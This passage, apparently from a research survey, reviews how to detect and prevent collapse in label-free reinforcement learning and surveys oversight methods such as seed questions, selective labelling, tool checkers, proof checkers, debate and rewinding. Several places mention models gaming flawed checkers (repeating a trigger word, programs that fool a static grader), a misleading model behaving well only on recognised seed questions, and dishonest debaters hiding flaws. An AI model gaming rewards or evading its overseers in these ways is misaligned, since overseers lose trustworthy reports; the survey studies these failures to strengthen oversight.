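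The gain measures novelty, not truth. A model stops producing new text whether it settles on right or wrong answers, and the rule would stop it at the same point either way. This limits the damage but doesn't show which answers to keep. Worse, a model that starts writing a new kind of nonsense could raise the gain for a while, because the small model has never seen anything like it.

### When the answers stop changing

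In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each question separately while training three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on the same maths problems used to test them. The models were trained by majority vote over 64 solutions per problem. The flip rate, which can be computed without labels, is the fraction of problems whose majority answer changed from one training step to the next.

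The flip rate is high early on, while right and wrong answers compete, and drops as one of them becomes dominant. For Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the flip rate had collapsed. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window because a correct answer that has lost the vote by the end of it rarely recovers. The flip rate fell before test accuracy did, so an overseer would have had some time to act.

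Tracking individual problems also revealed damage that doesn't show in the averages. Across the three models and two tests, 21.6% of problems got worse during training, while only 0.7% went from unsolvable to solvable. For Llama on MATH-500, 53.8% of problems got worse and 0.2% were new successes, yet average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. These figures are hard to reconcile. For the average to rise by 8 points, the other 46% of problems must have gained an average of about 18 points, plus enough to offset the losses. That could happen if training made the model far more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time and only slightly less reliable on those that got worse, but the 53.8% figure still calls for some caution.

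Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to adjust training. Their method reduces the reward while a problem's majority answer is still flipping, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and randomly skips updates on problems that were once contested and have since settled. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 45.5% accuracy over four tests, compared with 42.3% under ordinary voting. For Llama, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. So the flip rate is a good enough warning to act on without labels, though many problems still got worse.

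A falling flip rate doesn't reveal which answer won, since a problem that settles on the right answer stops flipping too. Lin and colleagues find the window most useful when the model starts out right between 30% and 70% of the time. When it starts near zero, the window barely opens, because the right answer never had a real chance of winning. The flip rate therefore helps least on the problems where supervisors need it most. A question with a popular wrong answer from the first step has the same flat flip rate as a question the model always gets right. Their method slightly reduces the reward on problems where one answer dominated from the start, but it does so whether that answer is right or wrong.

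### Predicting the winner before training

*The Race Is Decided Early!*, from November 2026, moves the warning to before the first update. It predicts which answer a question will lock into, using the model's starting probabilities and a measurement called the kernel. The kernel records how much a nudge to one answer's score moves the scores of the other answers, given that they all depend on the same parameters. If two answers lead at the start, then

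chance that the runner-up wins = chance that a standard normal random number exceeds (g + B) ÷ (σ√η)

Here g is the leader's initial advantage in log-odds, B is the shift from the other answers through the kernel, η is the effective step size, and σ measures the randomness in the votes. In a simulation of one question with no shift and a step size of 0.02, the runner-up won 30% of the time, so the leader's advantage was about half a standard deviation of the noise. With steps a quarter of that size, the noise would halve and the runner-up's chance would fall to about 15%.

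The researchers tested this on 500 ten-option questions for each of three models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Before training anything, they fixed their main predictions, which came from simulating training with the kernel frozen at its starting value. On questions whose outcome was uncertain, these predictions had Brier scores of about 0.12 to 0.16, while always predicting 50% would score 0.25. A statistical model fitted afterwards to the actual outcomes scored 0.06 to 0.08 worse. The formula was nearly as accurate as the simulation. The probabilities were not well calibrated, too extreme for the Llama model and too cautious for the larger Qwen model, so they are more useful for ranking questions than as exact probabilities.

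An overseer could use these predictions to decide where to use an expert's time. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, and on some of those an early label would probably have decided the outcome. But the formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, so it predicts lock-in with the same near-certainty whether the answer that starts far ahead is right or wrong. It also covers only single-token answers, such as the letter of an option, and the researchers leave open the case of long written solutions.

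### The Model Collapse Step

He and colleagues use collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. They train the model by majority vote, with settings chosen to make it fail fast, and record the step at which it collapses (the Model Collapse Step). Models that collapse later gain more from the ordinary training. Their seven models collapsed at steps between 14 and 195, and the step predicted the gains at least as well as the usual method, which counts how often at least one of many samples is right. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them with labels. He and colleagues list the measure as needing no true answers.

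This contradicts He and colleagues' own definition. The Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and an appendix defines reward accuracy as the share of solutions whose majority-vote reward equals the reward the true answer would have given. Computing that requires the true answer to every training problem. The training itself uses no labels, which is probably what they meant, but finding the step requires them.

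Reward accuracy also falls below the 1% threshold very late in a collapse. When five of eight solutions to the counting question end in 53, two in 47 and one in 46, only the one ending in 46 gets the reward it deserves, so reward accuracy is 12.5%. For accuracy to fall below 1% across a whole batch, the model's solutions have to agree almost unanimously on a wrong answer to practically every problem. An overseer without labels might approximate this threshold by waiting until the solutions to each problem all agree and the same few answers turn up for every problem, but somebody would first have to check that substitute against labelled runs.

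The test is meant for choosing a base model, and its dependence on labels does little harm there because a developer can run it on an old set of solved problems. But it can't detect failure during a run on questions that nobody can grade.

In the experiment on 32 misjudged problems, the model converged on answers that were nearly all wrong. Reward accuracy must therefore have been close to zero, and the measure would have recorded a collapse even though accuracy on other tests was rising. Unlike the information gain and the flip rate, the measure does react to a wrong consensus, but only because it uses the correct answers.

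### Planting questions with known answers

A trainer can look for collapse by mixing some questions with known answers into the training set and tracking the model's accuracy on them. The trainer should reward these questions by vote, like all the others, and use the labels only for measurement. If the labels set the reward, the model would learn those answers, and its accuracy on them would no longer indicate its accuracy on the rest.

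When Wang and colleagues compared stopping rules, using held-out questions with known answers beat using the information gain by 0.7 points on average, which gives an idea of the benefit. Seeds would also show which problems got worse, which matters if averages hide as much damage as Lin and colleagues report. The number of seeds limits how early a decline can be detected. Between rounds 4 and 8 of the main run by Wang and colleagues, accuracy fell by 4.7 points. With 100 seeds and one answer to each, the standard error of such a change is about 7 points, so the fall would be too small to detect. With 1,000 seeds, the standard error is about 2.2 points. Asking the same questions each time and sampling several answers to each would reduce this error.

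Seed questions, which experts can answer, reveal failures that spread across questions. If a shared bias pushes every answer towards 1, the seed answers shift too. But the seeds don't reveal a wrong consensus confined to the hard questions. A model could stay at 90% accuracy on the seeds while the vote made it certain of wrong answers to most other questions, and the run would look healthy to the overseer. Elicitation on questions no one can check could fail unnoticed in the same way.

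Harder seeds narrow the gap, but at the edge of expertise the answer key is sometimes wrong, as the specialists behind the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval* discovered. A model that moved from the expert's mistake to the truth would then look as if it were failing, so an overseer should recheck the key as well as the model when an answer goes from being marked right to being marked wrong. The seeds also need to be unpublished and to look like the other questions. Otherwise the model may remember their answers, and a model that set out to mislead could behave well only on the questions it recognised.

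Seeds become a less reliable test with repeated use, even if no label enters the reward. A developer who tries twenty training setups and keeps the one that scores best on the seeds has selected partly for luck, so that setup's seed score will overstate how well it does elsewhere. Using fresh seeds for each final run would avoid this, as long as someone can keep writing questions that are hard enough and still know the answers.

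## How much outside evidence is needed

A trainer can use labels on seed questions to detect that a run is failing, but the labels correct nothing unless they are part of the reward. Stabilisers that use no outside evidence can delay collapse while leaving a wrong consensus in place. The remaining option is to include some correct answers or imperfect checks in the reward and find out how few are enough.

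### Choosing which answers to buy

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) first compares three training runs on the same maths problems. One used true labels, one used majority votes, and one used majority votes but gave zero weight to any problem on which the vote was wrong. The ordinary vote run improved and then collapsed, while the run without the wrong votes stayed stable, so wrong votes caused the collapse in these models. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that errors from wrong votes mostly cancel, though that finding came from the first 20 steps of training.

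Removing every wrong vote takes a label for every problem, so Wang and colleagues asked which labels matter most. Their measure is the gap between two lists of scores for the same group of solutions, one computed from the true label and one from the vote. Both lists hold the normalised scores that GRPO uses. The gap is the straight-line distance between the lists:

gap = √(sum over solutions of (score from the label − score from the vote)²)

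In the counting question, five of the eight solutions end in the wrong answer, 53. The gap depends on how many of the other three end in the right answer, 47.

| Solutions ending in 47 | Gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 5.7 |

Labels are most useful when some of the model's solutions are right but the vote picks a wrong answer. If the vote is right, the gap is zero and a label would change nothing. If no solution is right, a label stops the model from being rewarded for a wrong answer but gives it no correct solution to learn from.

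Computing the gap requires the label, so the method, called CARE, predicts the gap instead. It trains two small networks on the labels obtained so far, using the spread of the votes, the lengths of the solutions and the model's internal activations as inputs. The first network estimates whether the vote is right. CARE keeps the vote as the reward for the 10% or 25% of problems, depending on the model, with the most reliable votes. For the rest, the second network estimates how many outvoted solutions are correct, and CARE obtains labels where the expected gap is largest, for up to 20% of all problems. It discards the remaining 55% to 70%.

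The researchers trained four models on DAPO-17k for two passes and averaged accuracy over six sets of competition problems:

| Model | Votes only | Labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | Labels for the 20% with the largest true gap, votes for the rest | CARE | Labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2% | 22.9% | 22.8% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0% | 32.2% | 35.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
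| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 26.3% | 26.2% | 27.6% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Labeling randomly chosen problems gained almost nothing. If the vote is wrong on 40% of problems, labeling a random fifth of all problems corrects only eight in every hundred and leaves 32 wrong. Labeling the problems the model was least certain about did no better.

Gupta and Joshi say that in this experiment, labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when targeted but not when random. However, targeting wasn't the only difference, because CARE also discards most of the problems, while the random baseline keeps them and rewards them by vote. When Wang and colleagues trained the rival methods on only their labelled fifth, each did better than when it also used votes for the rest. For the smallest Qwen model, even labels chosen with perfect knowledge of the gap didn't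 help while votes supplied the other rewards. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from not training on doubtful votes, which requires no labels.

The clearest case is a set of logic puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, CARE used only the labelled fifth of these puzzles and no votes. It averaged 21.0%, compared with 20.9% with labels for every puzzle and 3.6% with votes alone.

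On the maths problems, a labelling budget of 40% was enough for the smallest model to match full labelling. Even a fifth of DAPO-17k is about 3,500 answers per pass, and the method assumes that somebody can answer whichever questions the networks pick. The networks pick questions on which the model's majority answer is probably wrong. At the edge of expertise, experts may well find those questions the hardest too, so the most useful labels would be the least reliable.

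### Checkers that are often wrong

Evidence is easier to get from a checker that sometimes makes mistakes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each solution into a short Python program. A solution passes if the program gives the same final answer. Solutions that pass get ω votes each, where ω is a fixed number above 1, and the rest get one vote each. The answer with the most votes sets the reward, as in ordinary majority voting.

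Gupta and Joshi report that only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed were correct. A pass can still be useful evidence, because most solutions to hard problems are wrong to begin with. Suppose that 10 of 100 solutions are right, and that the checker passes 8 of those 10 and 18 of the 90 wrong ones. Only 31% of the solutions that pass are right, but that is about three times the 10% rate among all the solutions.

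The weighted vote can pick the correct answer even when the checker makes some mistakes. Suppose that out of 64 solutions, nine end in 53, six end in the correct answer, 47, and the rest give various other answers. A plain vote picks 53. If the checker passes five of the six correct solutions and two of the nine that end in 53, and each passing solution counts as ω = 4 votes instead of one, then 47 gets 21 votes and 53 gets 15. Training went worse when the vote counted only the solutions that passed, perhaps because one mistaken pass can decide the vote when the checker rejects nearly everything else.

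Liao and colleagues trained five models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on the test problems themselves. Weighted voting beat plain voting on all 15 combinations of model and test, but the gains were modest, averaging 1.5 to 2.9 points per model. Some of the plain-voting figures come from an earlier paper's runs rather than matched reruns. Most of the individual gains are about as large as the variation between runs, though gains on all 15 combinations are unlikely to be luck. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, weighted voting added 0.2 points on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 2 points on the hardest, which fits the idea that it helps where popular answers are wrong.

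Whether the Python program adds outside evidence depends on what it computes. If it repeats the mistake of ignoring the overlap, it adds 33 and 20 and prints 53, confirming the wrong answer. If it checks each number from 1 to 100 and counts the matches, it prints the correct answer, 47. The interpreter does the arithmetic correctly in both cases, but which arithmetic it does depends on the program the language model writes.

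As with randomly flipped labels, a checker's random mistakes shrink the average training signal without turning it, by a factor that Gupta and Joshi call J:

J = share of right solutions that pass − share of wrong solutions that pass

The checker in the example has J = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B learned from rewards flipped on 40% of questions, which made J only 0.2. Its MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, so the formula doesn't cover every case.

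Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In a controlled arithmetic task, a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python" drove accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi report that using a fully trusted checker on every tenth step let some stalled runs improve slowly. Preventing collapse required the trusted checker on every second step, which is much more outside evidence than a fifth of the problems. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

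Drawing more samples can't always make up for a weak checker either. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, analyse a system that draws N candidates and keeps the one the checker scores highest. If true quality and the checker's score follow a bell curve together with correlation ρ, then

expected quality of the pick = ρ × expected highest score among N candidates

With ρ = 0.5, it takes about 31 candidates to match what a perfect checker gets from four. But the formula held only under its assumptions. In a small test on writing programs, the checker judged each program by which instructions it contained, without running it. The true score of its picks peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, because the larger search found programs that fooled the checker. A checker that ran the programs reached 0.83 at 2,048 candidates.

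Reddy and Karmakar repaired this with a small share of real outcomes. In one reinforcement learning run, a fixed reward model gave ever higher scores while the true reward fell by 90%. Refitting the same reward model on a stream of executed results, 10% of the total, kept the true reward about six times as high as it was with the fixed model. Updating it with the same number of verdicts from a language model worked less well, so the benefit came from the execution results and not just from the updates. The checker also learned about ten times as much per label from running the programs it currently rated highest as from running random ones. These are small experiments in a paper that mainly argues for a research programme, but they agree with the results on selective labelling that labels are most useful where the current reward is about to mislead.

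### Countdown

He and colleagues tried a method that seems to need no outside evidence. In the Countdown game, a player combines three or four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 7 and the target is 22, one answer is 3 × 5 + 7. Finding an expression requires search, but a few steps of arithmetic are enough to check it.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 of these puzzles. After the model wrote an expression, a second prompt asked the same model whether the expression used only the given numbers, used each exactly once, was valid arithmetic and equalled the target. The model received the reward if it answered "true". On 1,000 held-out puzzles, both models scored well above the same models trained on a confidence reward.

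The share of verdicts that matched the truth dipped near step 200, as the model started to exploit its own leniency, then recovered and settled above 50%. That level is weak evidence, since a judge that approved everything would reach 60% if 60% of the expressions were right. The true success rate is better evidence, and it kept rising throughout. The paper is a little unclear about where the game's real scoring program was used, but that program can't have set the reward in this run, or the verdicts would have matched the truth all along.

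He and colleagues class this as an external reward. By the definitions used here it is an intrinsic signal, because the model being trained produces the verdicts itself. People supplied the rules in the prompt, and those rules and the puzzle's numbers determine whether an expression is correct, so the judge only has to do the arithmetic and needs no new facts. This kind of improvement is consistent with the argument from information, because the question already implies the answer.

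The answer "1" can win a majority vote on every problem because a vote compares answers only with one another. The self-check compares each answer with the question, so Countdown is a counterexample to the idea that every signal from a model's own outputs must end in collapse. The sharpening theorem from He and colleagues doesn't apply to it.

Countdown is also a very favorable case. The base 1.7-billion-parameter model learned with only one of two similarly worded checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version worked with both and rose from above 60% to above 80%. Instruction tuning had already given that version outside evidence. The game is also within human competence, since anyone with a calculator can check an answer.

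Self-checking should get weaker as checking gets closer in difficulty to solving. As an earlier section described, small models can be no better than guessing when they judge their own maths answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of model judges that had no answer key. The share of wrong answers the judges caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models being judged got stronger. The judges also rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of the problems and 49% to the hardest quarter. The study involved no training, and training would probably make things worse.

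### Early checks and late ones

If checks are scarce, a trainer also has to decide when to use them. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, studied this in a system where models copy one another, with no reinforcement learning.

A shared record has 16 slots, each holding one of two values, and 14 start out wrong. At an ordinary step, a language model reads three slots picked at random and writes the value it finds most plausible into another random slot. At a checking step, a program writes the true value into a random slot. If the model always follows the majority of the three reports and a fraction x of the slots is wrong, it writes a wrong value with probability

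g(x) = 3x² − 2x³

At x = 14/16 this is 96%, so errors spread. At x = 1/2 it is exactly 50%, and below that the correct value spreads instead.

Now suppose that a constant fraction u of all steps are checks. Errors hold steady when (1 − u) × g(x) = x, which simplifies to (1 − u)(3x − 2x²) = 1. The largest value that 3x − 2x² can take is 9/8, so no wrong majority can hold steady once u is above 1/9. A thinner stream of checks, however long it goes on, tends to leave the wrong majority where it is. (This is the smooth approximation. In a small record, luck can still tip it.)

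The experiment allowed 12 checks in 128 steps, or 9.4%, just under that threshold. Gupta ran GPT-4.1 mini and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano 18 times on each of three schedules, with the checks all at the start, spread evenly, or all at the end.

| Model | When the checks came | Average share wrong at the end | Runs ending all right | Runs ending all wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Early | 34% | 11 | 6 |
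| GPT-4.1 mini | Spread | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Late | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Early | 51% | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Spread | 42% | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Late | 31% | 4 | 0 |

With GPT-4.1 mini, which followed the majority almost perfectly, early checks could end well or badly. They brought the record near the tipping point, and the models' copying then carried it to one extreme or the other. Late checks repaired some slots but left no time for the repairs to spread. Twelve random checks on a fully wrong record leave about 46% of it wrong on average, and the late runs match that figure. GPT-4.1 nano followed the majority much more loosely, and on average its late checks left the fewest errors and its early checks the most.

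After correction for four comparisons, the uncertainty ranges for the differences from the spread schedule all include zero. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that early checks are better on average, though the split of 11 and 6 fits the theory well.

According to the theory, nine random checks are enough to bring the expected share of errors below half, but the record then recovers only 52% of the time. Recovering 95% of the time takes 23 random checks, more than the 16 slots, because random checks often land on slots that are already right. Checking each slot once would fix every error with 16 checks. Reading the true value once and copying it into all the slots would take a single check.

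A trainer can reuse a label every time its question comes up, which is closer to that last option. The tipping point is the part that carries over to self-rewarded training. Evidence from earlier sections suggests that a question's answer locks in early and that correct answers which lose the early votes rarely come back. A label should therefore be more useful before the answer locks in, but none of these studies compared early and late labels in a training run.

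### Proofs and research results

In mathematics, a little outside evidence can be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra settled nine open conjectures, and the proof checker Lean could check the results without an answer key. A proof checker can also supply rewards on a large scale. Reddy and Karmakar point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024. A program translated millions of problems into formal language, Lean checked AlphaProof's proofs, and the system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

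A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the problem. This takes little work for a famous question with a one-sentence statement, but more when a program translates thousands of problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five collections of formal problems that recorded 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. When a system translated answers into formal language before proving them, about 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct.

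Proofs can also make self-rewarded training work. In *JURY-RL*, the majority answer earned a reward only if the Lean proof checker accepted a proof of it. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers for three models, with average scores such as 35.40 against 35.56 over nine tests. The proof supplied the outside evidence, so no one had to write an answer key.

Empirical research is at the other extreme. As Reddy and Karmakar acknowledge, nobody has yet found a way to translate a claim such as "this drug target is promising" into a form that a proof checker can test. A program can confirm that an experiment ran to the end, but an expert still has to judge whether it answers the question it was meant to answer.

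How often a supervisor will be in that position depends on how one counts, and the boundary is less sharp than the two examples suggest. Reddy and Karmakar say that checks that are sound, easy to run and hold up under pressure exist only in formal domains, such as proofs, running programs and the rules of games. Yang and colleagues say that many practical tasks, including complex work by agents, have no automatic check. Even code is only partly checkable. In an audit that Gupta and Joshi review, a persistent attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests in 28.5% of sampled software tasks.

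For tasks without a check, developers often have a model grade responses against a rubric, a list of things a good response should contain. In one medical study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a weak judge graded responses during training. Among the criteria it newly counted as met, the share that were actually unmet grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such drift. But judges that saw no rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric left out much of what made an answer good, a problem that a better judge can't fix.

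### What other oversight methods assume

Researchers have also proposed ways to supervise a large amount of work with a small amount of trusted judgement. Each assumes something specific about the overseer or the models.

Weak-to-strong supervision trains a strong model on labels from a weaker supervisor, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes. This assumes that the mistakes are hard to learn or easy to recognise. If the supervisor is wrong in a regular way, the strong model can learn the pattern of its mistakes, much like the reporter that learned to say what a person would believe. Checking whether the model learned the intended answers or the mistakes requires trusted answers to at least some of the hard questions.

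In debate, two strong models argue for different answers before a weaker judge, who then decides. The judge can settle questions that would take far too long to work through alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's errors. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate's guarantee assumes one of the models is arguing for the truth. If both models share a misconception, neither has a reason to expose it. They also cite obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a case so tangled that the honest one can't locate the flaw.

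Guan and colleagues drop the assumption of a truthful model and rely instead on being able to reset it. Because the model is software, an overseer can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different one. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first.

They treat the task as a long computation that draws on many small judgements, such as whether a given page of a company's records shows a breach of a given law. An *oracle*, which may stand for a human expert, can make any one of these judgements correctly, but there are too many for it to make them all. The model claims a final answer and commits to every small judgement behind it. The overseer then does two things:

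1. It checks, by asking about a few places in the model's record of the computation, that the final answer follows from the claimed judgements.
2. It picks some of those judgements at random and asks the oracle about them.

The method works only for computations that are *robust*, meaning that the final answer stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the small judgements are wrong. If the final answer is false, more than that fraction of the judgements must be false. With ε = 5%, checking 59 judgements at random will then find at least one false one more than 95% of the time, whether the computation uses a thousand judgements or a million.

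In a test with handwritten digits, a small image classifier served as the oracle, and the computation took the majority of up to 67 million of its outputs. The overseer typically consulted the classifier about 76 times, with a tiny chance of accepting a wrong answer. For the largest computations, the model being checked took about 60 times as long as it would have taken to do them directly.

The protocol saves a lot of expert time, but the expert's judgement is still the standard. If the oracle has a consistent blind spot, the protocol certifies whatever answer follows from it. It also works only if the model cannot store notes that survive the rewinding. Many real questions also aren't robust. For example, if a single page among hundreds proves that a company broke the law, one false judgement about that page changes the verdict, and 59 random samples will probably miss that judgement.
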